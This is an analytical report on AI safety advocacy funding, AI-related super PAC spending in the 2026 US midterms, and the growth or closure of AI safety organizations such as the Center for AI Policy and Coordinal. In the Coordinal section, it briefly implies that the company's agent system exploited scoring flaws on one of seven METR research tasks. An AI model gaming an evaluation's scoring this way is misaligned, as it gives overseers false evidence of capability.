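Some published totals combine the two sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. That total includes money from both Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz, so it doesn't show how much went toward opposing regulation. It also includes many gifts that the recipients had not spent on elections. The tracker that Stan cites counts $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on both sides, across 68 House and Senate races.

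Gage gives a combined total of $44.4 million for the groups that wanted stronger rules. That is more than twice Williams's estimate of what all direct advocacy received in a year, although his estimate covered lobbying and similar work rather than campaign ads. Around the time Williams made his estimate, someone familiar with the field's advocacy groups wrote that some gifts to politicians and political committees looked five times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. This was a personal judgment, but many donors evidently came to a similar view.

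### The November 2026 elections

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress and that the super PACs favoring lighter regulation struggled to win races with their money. Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure was about $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost, as did the network's Republican candidates in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina. Its winning candidates mostly held safe seats. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent and promised to continue through 2028.

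Democrats supported by Public First won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. The California winner was Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed safety bill SB 1047. Most of the Republicans the group supported lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In one Florida House race, Leading the Future supported the winning Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican Scott Singer.

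Gage counts 11 targets of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, all of whom lost. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so the count covers ten people. Gage also warns that most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

Party affiliation explains most of these results. Democrats generally won and Republicans generally lost, whichever side's AI money had paid for their ads. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails opposed, is more interesting because the national swing toward Democrats cannot explain it, although local issues could have decided that race.

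Success rates are no more informative, because a group can raise its rate by giving to candidates who would win anyway, as Leading the Future often did. In races with a declared winner, PaidForPolitics calculates that 69% of the lighter-regulation side's general-election money supported the winning side, compared with 77% for Public First's side. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The results show that large sums did not rescue unpopular candidates, but not how much ads about AI changed votes.

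### Whether funders' ties to AI companies shape their grants

Critics have long complained that many AI safety funders have personal and financial ties to the companies they want to make safer. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to the companies and that other people should take the lead. Another critic described how this could happen. Effective altruists made AI safety a priority and took jobs at companies such as Anthropic. As the companies became enormously valuable, their employees grew rich and began giving money to the movement's organizations, some of which test, study or criticize the same companies.

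Most of the large funders in the digest have some connection to a leading AI company. Curi notes that Coefficient Giving is close to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organization now called Macroscopic Ventures also took part. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Companies can also support safety groups directly, as Anthropic did when it invested in Goodfire in 2025.

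It is harder to show that these ties affect which groups get money. After the Center for AI Policy closed, one reader found it suspicious that so little money went to advocates when leading donors would profit from the success of AI companies. Tristan Williams did not think profit was the motive. He suspected that some funders trusted the companies to act responsibly and so considered it too early to lobby for strict laws. The reader agreed that the funders were sincere but thought bias could still affect their decisions, because they might choose staff and grantees who already shared their trust in the companies.

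Tallinn's grants are the best evidence against the simplest version of the charge. He has a stake in Anthropic, but that evidently did not stop him from funding its opponents. His fund supported the Center for AI Policy and PauseAI, both of which wanted the government to restrict AI companies. His stated priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. But his fund gave $35 million in 2025, less than a tenth of Coefficient's total, so his grants alone can't do much to balance the field's funding.

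Coefficient's support for ARI and Anthropic's support for Public First also show that people close to the companies will fund advocacy for some regulation. A critic could answer that Anthropic will support rules it can accept, and that a better test is whether anyone will fund groups that want to stop it from building more powerful models. The evidence on that is mixed. Tallinn has funded such groups, but the largest grantmaker has not publicly done so on a similar scale.

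The tax rules, the difficulty of evaluating lobbying and the fear of a backlash would limit advocacy's share of funding even if no funder owned AI stock. Separating these causes from the influence of company ties would require comparing groups that were similar in quality and work but differed in how strongly they criticized the companies. Grantmakers rarely publish the applications they reject, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

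Refusing certain donations only partly protects a group. IAPS's rule against taking money from for-profit organizations would bar a direct gift from Anthropic, but not a personal donation from an Anthropic employee or a grant from a foundation whose donor holds Anthropic shares.

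## Which organizations grew, changed or closed by late 2026

Most of the well-known organizations founded in 2023 still existed three years later. Closed organizations drop out of directories, so a fair measure of survival has to count every organization founded in a given year, even those the directories omit.

### The organizations founded in 2023

McAleese's tables contain five of the 11 policy organizations in the table below. Of the other six, two were very small. StakeOut.AI, whose founders included Harry Luk and the MIT researcher Peter Park, tried to warn the public about AI's threat to their jobs and safety. According to Into AI Safety's *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (3)*, it dissolved in late February 2024 because no grantmaker would fund it. It probably started in 2023, since it had already sought grants by then. The Campaign for AI Safety, founded by Nik Samoylov, tested messages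 in favor of a moratorium on more capable AI. When *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org* appeared, the campaign had $2,073.24 in its account, less than it spent in a week.

The technical organizations are the nine independent ones that McAleese dated to 2023, plus Palisade Research, which he probably dated a year late. "Larger" means clearly larger than in the organization's first months. The full-time equivalent (FTE) counts are McAleese's estimates from September 2025.

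| Organization | Kind | State | Latest size or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Policy | Larger | 34 employees, spring 2026 |
| PauseAI | Policy | Larger | 20 FTEs |
| ControlAI | Policy | Larger | 10 FTEs |
| SaferAI | Policy | Active | 14 FTEs |
| Safe AI Forum | Policy | Active | 8 FTEs |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy | Active | Added a fellowship; began as a team of 11 |
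| CAIS Action Fund | Policy | Active | Two employees in 2023; no later figure |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Policy | Active, very small | 1 FTE |
| Center for AI Policy | Policy | Closed | May 2025, with about ten staff |
| StakeOut.AI | Policy | Closed | February 2024 |
| Campaign for AI Safety | Policy | Unknown | No figure after 2023 |
| METR | Technical | Larger | 31 FTEs |
| Apollo Research | Technical | Larger | 19 FTEs |
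| Timaeus | Technical | Larger | 8 FTEs |
| London Initiative for Safe AI | Technical | Active | 10 FTEs |
| Palisade Research | Technical | Active | 6 FTEs; now also lobbies |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group, Prague | Technical | Active | 5 FTEs |
| Cadenza Labs | Technical | Active | 3 FTEs |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Technical | Active | 3 FTEs |
| Orthogonal | Technical | Active, very small | 1 FTE |
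| Realm Labs | Technical | Unknown since 2025 | 6 FTEs |

Eight of the 11 policy organizations (73%) and nine of the ten technical ones (90%) appear to have survived. Excluding the two whose status is unknown, the shares are 80% and 100%. The difference could easily be due to chance. If two of these 21 organizations closed at random, both would be policy organizations about 26% of the time.

The technical figure is also probably too high. Nearly all the technical organizations come from a list made in 2025, which would tend to miss a small group that started in 2023 and folded within a year. The two policy closures are on record because people connected with those organizations explained them publicly. For several of the smallest technical groups, the latest evidence of activity is an entry on the AISafety.com map in March 2026. This evidence is weak because the map then still listed as active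 a New York University group that McAleese recorded as closed in 2024. *Map of AI Safety v2* promised a separate section for discontinued projects, but an entry can be moved there only after somebody notices the closure.

The cohort shows how much survivorship bias can matter. All five policy groups in McAleese's tables survived, so those tables alone would give a survival rate of 100%. Both known closures are among the six groups he missed.

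### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers, including Thomas Larsen, launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023. None had worked in politics. They made their first professional hires that winter, and much of the founding team left soon afterward. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer with experience in product safety and regulatory compliance who had joined as legislative director, became executive director but kept his old duties. He also wrote all the fundraising applications until October 2024. The center averaged about six full-time staff and didn't reach ten until January 2025.

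It aimed to persuade Congress to pass strict, binding rules for the most advanced AI. Green-Lowe chose Congress because a new president can cancel an executive order and the federal government can override a state law, whereas Congress rarely repeals its laws. The center published a model bill in April 2024 that would have set up a licensing system. A year later it issued a version that gave private auditors a larger role and federal officials a smaller one, which was meant to appeal more to Republicans.

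Under the 2025 version, a developer would have to get a private audit of any highly advanced system before releasing it. A small new federal office would review the audit and could block the release if it wasn't satisfied. The office would have special hiring powers to recruit people able to judge the audits. Green-Lowe reasoned that outside evaluators have little bargaining power while testing is voluntary, because a company can rush them, give them an early version of the model or refuse to be tested.

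In case an audit missed something, the bill would also make a developer share liability for a catastrophe with the companies and users who had helped cause it. Groups of victims could sue if the tangible damage reached $1 billion. The largest data centers would have to meet security standards and identify their customers. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. The government would have limited emergency powers to stop an AI system that was causing a disaster.

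The center did not ask for a pause in AI development. Green-Lowe wrote that when its lobbyists raised the idea, congressional staff gave them blank stares and the meeting soon ended. But the bill would have given the government records of who owned the chips. Without those records, the government would need months of preparation before it could enforce a pause.

In just under two years the center held 406 meetings with congressional staff, or about four a week. Its eight briefings, on subjects from education to cybersecurity, reached more than 150 staffers. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at the event. The center endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed endorser of one that would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers.

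The best evidence of the center's influence is that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. The edits gave a safety office more power, protected safety officials' financial independence, and assigned new powers to an agency that could use them. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would breach Washington custom, so outsiders can't judge how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed, but that Congress passed very little. Tristan Williams, who worked at the center, later wrote that nobody really knew how much it had achieved.

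In 2024 several donors wrote the center six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took 80 hours and raising the money for that person's salary took one. In 2025 the center's funding fell by more than half. It needed $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance, and by May it had about $150,000, enough for little more than a month.

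Green-Lowe appealed to the public that month. His remaining options were applications to several funders, some of which would not pay until autumn, and a private donor whose gift depended on the tax authorities approving a companion charity. He saw no way to shrink the center, because its two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and they needed policy specialists and organizers to support them.

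The appeal did not raise enough, and Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that the center was closing for lack of funding, though new donors might still revive it. In its last normal week, the staff finished estimating what the model bill would cost companies and the government.

### Why the center lost its funding

People who knew the center gave three main explanations: it had made mistakes, funders set too high a bar for advocacy, and funders preferred research.

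The evidence that the center made its own mistakes is fairly strong. Several people familiar with its funding told Williams that the center's problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. They said it had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. A reorganization only partly fixed this. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, which contributed to two founders leaving. Green-Lowe defended his team, but he acknowledged that when the center tried to hire at lower salaries in 2024, it attracted candidates with serious and obvious problems.

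The refusals are hard to interpret. Green-Lowe listed eight funders that had turned the center down in 2025, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and said none would share a specific criticism of its work. Some had found more promising places for their money, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the center wasn't a good use of funds.

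One reader of his appeal, a safety researcher, thought other donors should take this seriously. Large funders often know things the public doesn't and have little reason to criticize a grantee openly, so a group that all of them have refused may have a problem that an individual donor can't see. Others who had worked with the center disagreed. One called it among the best at what it did in Washington and quoted a congressional staffer who had found one of its demonstrations "terrifying."

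Silence from funders does not show which side was right. If several funders relied on the same few critics, eight refusals are much weaker evidence than they seem. Once word spread that the center might close, donors had another reason to hold back, because relationships with congressional offices lose most of their value if the organization disappears. One prospective donor was unwilling to give alone but would have joined a group whose members paid only if they could raise enough together. Another decided to give $10,000.

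The other two explanations concern the whole field. Williams thought funders were too cautious about advocacy and more comfortable judging research. Advocacy's small share of the field's funding is consistent with both explanations.

Neither explains the sudden change, because both were presumably just as true in 2024, when the center raised money easily. ARI's growth is also evidence against them, since ARI has the same legal form as the center, also lobbies Congress, and had Open Philanthropy's support. A defender of the center could reply that ARI asked for milder measures, so its success shows only that funders will pay for moderate advocacy. That may be true of Open Philanthropy, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported both the center and PauseAI, which wanted stricter measures than the center did.

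Some conditions changed between 2024 and 2025. A new president rescinded the executive order on AI, which may be why some funders lost interest in federal politics. Someone who worked in government relations said that press coverage tying advocacy groups to their funders had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also announced that it would limit grants to 501(c)(4)s.

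The center most likely ran short of money because its reputation fell just as federal advocacy became less attractive to donors, and because its funders' long-standing caution left it few alternatives. Green-Lowe said the shortfall was not a planning failure, because a staff of ten had looked modest by 2024 standards. But the center had no guaranteed income and hardly any reserves, so it could not survive one bad year.

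Nobody immediately replaced it. A few months later, Williams knew of no other advocacy group still developing a comprehensive federal safety bill, and he had assembled the center's internal documents for anyone who wanted to try. Other groups had more success in the states. California's SB 53, which the Secure AI Project co-sponsored, became law that September. In December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which the project had also worked on. Both laws require less of developers than the center's bill would have, and Green-Lowe's objection still applies, since Congress could override either law.

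### Coordinal, a technical organization that closed

Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau formed the startup Coordinal Research during Catalyze Impact's first program to automate AI safety research. Companies were already automating the research that makes AI more capable, and the founders wanted safety research to keep up. A researcher would describe an experiment, such as repeating a published result with one change. Coordinal's system would set up a computer, write the code, run the experiment and return a report with a record of what the AI agents had done. In its first funding pitch, Coordinal estimated that a reasonably sized research question would cost roughly $100, excluding any spending on specialized processors.

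Coordinal's founders spent much of early 2025 writing grant applications, none of which succeeded. In April, an investor who had earlier turned them down reconsidered after an email that took about three hours to write, and invested $125,000. That felt like a lot at the time, but what remained after computing and contractors could pay two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most six months.

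Thibodeau left in October. Mehta found another co-founder in November, parted with him in late January 2026, and then made a final attempt alone. During that attempt, the system's average score on METR's research-engineering tasks rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month. A score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. On six of the seven tasks, the system reliably produced real results instead of exploiting flaws in the scoring. But when Mehta showed the public version of the product to a friend in February, the friend couldn't work out how to use it.

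Mehta stopped work soon afterward. Coefficient Giving had been interested in a team to automate replicating research, but in April it declined a $1 million budget because the applicant lacked research experience. Coordinal still formally exists and could restart.

In a postmortem that May, Mehta blamed the closure partly on money and partly on personal decisions. One person had tried to do the work of a manager, a research engineer and a cloud engineer, and had shown the product to hardly anyone. The strong test results came six to ten months later than they could have, after a long effort to build a complete platform. Mehta also suggested that too small a grant may do harm, because it keeps a founder working without providing enough to succeed.

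Another cause was that large AI companies kept building the same tools as Coordinal. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made one of Mehta's early systems obsolete and later added features like those of another. Newer models could soon match or beat the test scores without Coordinal's help. An outside group that builds general tools for researchers is competing with companies that have far more engineers. The Center for AI Policy did not have this problem, because no AI company was going to lobby for its licensing bill in its place.

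The two closures had other causes in common. Both organizations lost founders early, left one person doing several jobs, and depended on a few funders who were slow to answer or gave little explanation. The center already had an established program when it lost the donors who paid for it, while Coordinal never raised enough to test its idea properly. Coordinal's experience weakens the claim that advocacy groups fail because funders prefer research, since a technical founder with a doctorate in machine learning was turned down for having too little research experience.

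Two organizations that helped people enter the field, and so count as neither policy nor technical safety organizations, closed after they had trouble getting funding. Arkose held introductory calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78% of them said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. According to *Arkose is closing*, the organization applied to every major funder of such work and received little or no feedback. AI Safety Support, an older group, ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. By then its leader was too burned out to continue even with full funding, according to *Shutting down AI Safety Support*.

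Almost any nonprofit that closes has run out of money, so "lack of funding" explains little unless we also know why donors stopped giving or never started. Only Coordinal and the Center for AI Policy left accounts detailed enough to try to work out why, and people with a stake in the outcome wrote both accounts.

### Organizations that grew

ARI grew more than any other policy organization in the cohort. In late 2023 it had two co-founders and one known donor. By spring 2026 it had 34 employees, more than three times as many as the Center for AI Policy had at its largest. Many of ARI's employees had worked in government. An early version of ARI's *Team* lists a senator's former chief of staff as head of government affairs, and a later version includes a former US foreign affairs officer. Legis1 reported that ARI had hired an outside lobbying firm and registered two first-time federal lobbyists.

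ControlAI had about ten full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025. Its expansion from Britain into the United States suggests that it had grown since its first campaign, but without an early staff count the amount of growth is unknown. PauseAI relies on its members as well as its paid staff. By 2025 its American branch had more than 15 local groups, whose members had helped it get over 100 meetings with state and federal policymakers. Like the CAIS Action Fund, the branch was still seeking funding that year.

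Among technical safety organizations, METR had 31 FTEs by September 2025. Its parent, the Alignment Research Center, had three people in total three years earlier. METR's staff now include Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy. Apollo Research grew from a founding team of several people to 19 FTEs. Goodfire, a year younger than Apollo, had three founders in 2024 and 29 FTEs by September 2025. It raised $150 million in February 2026 and may have grown considerably since then, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to its size in late 2026.

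ARI can only be roughly compared with the technical groups. Its figure counts employees in spring 2026, while theirs are estimates of full-time equivalents (FTEs) made at least six months earlier. McAleese's estimates can also be far off. He estimated that UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had ten technical FTEs, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. Even with an error that large, METR, Apollo and Goodfire would still be much larger than when they started, but their ranking by size could easily change.

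Growth was also concentrated in a few organizations. METR and Apollo had 50 of the 92 FTEs at the cohort's ten technical groups, and six of the other eight had six or fewer each. The policy groups probably follow a similar pattern, with ARI well ahead, but too many of them lack a recent staff count to be sure.

### Changes of purpose, form and name

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the theory of alignment for most of its history, but in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. In September 2025 its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

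Other technical people and organizations have also moved toward policy work. Larsen went from MIRI to the Center for AI Policy, Palisade has begun to lobby, and Mehta was considering advocacy after Coordinal. Some of the growth in policy work since 2023 therefore came from people and organizations that the technical safety field had already trained or funded.

Ought, an alignment research charity, changed direction when most of its staff left for the company Elicit. The charity recovered most of what it had spent by selling its shares in Elicit, while few research nonprofits return any of their donors' money. Donors would have been much worse off if Ought had handed over its staff and software without keeping a stake. Still, they had no vote on the change, and those who had paid for alignment research could reasonably feel that they had financed a startup. The repayment also doesn't show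 whether Elicit has made AI safer, which was the donors' original aim.

The British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, but neither institute closed. In February Britain's became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security and none on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a turn away from regulation. That September McAleese estimated that the British institute had 75 full-time-equivalent staff across technical and policy work and the American one had ten.

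The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, closed on April 16, 2024, after its relations with the university's Faculty of Philosophy deteriorated. The faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. ChatGPT and a shortage of donors had little to do with the closure. Universities give new research groups an office, a payroll and a respected name, but they can also close a group that donors would support. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, had already become independent and stayed open.

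The alignment group at New York University ended after its leader, Sam Bowman, went to work at Anthropic. A professor's group seldom continues after the professor leaves.

### Mergers and splits

Few mergers are publicly documented. The clearest example is Coordinal, which combined Mehta's Lyra Research with Thibodeau's Vectis AI in early 2025. Neither had funding at the time, according to Coordinal Research, so this was closer to two founders joining forces than to a merger of working organizations. The founders separated before the end of the year. No outright merger of two policy groups is publicly known, although small groups can combine without announcing it.

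Nonprofits have less reason to merge than companies do. They have no owners who could profit from a sale, and at least one director loses a job in a merger. Policy groups may also benefit from staying separate, because a coalition can then show legislators a longer list of supporters. When a group closes without merging, others sometimes take over part of its work. AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group, took on several of AI Safety Support's main tasks.

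Splits are easier to find. Stop AI's founders left PauseAI over civil disobedience, and PauseAI itself soon split into several legal entities to operate in different countries. PauseAI says its British company was incorporated on December 28, 2023, and its American nonprofit was registered in California on January 24, 2024, eight months after the campaign began.
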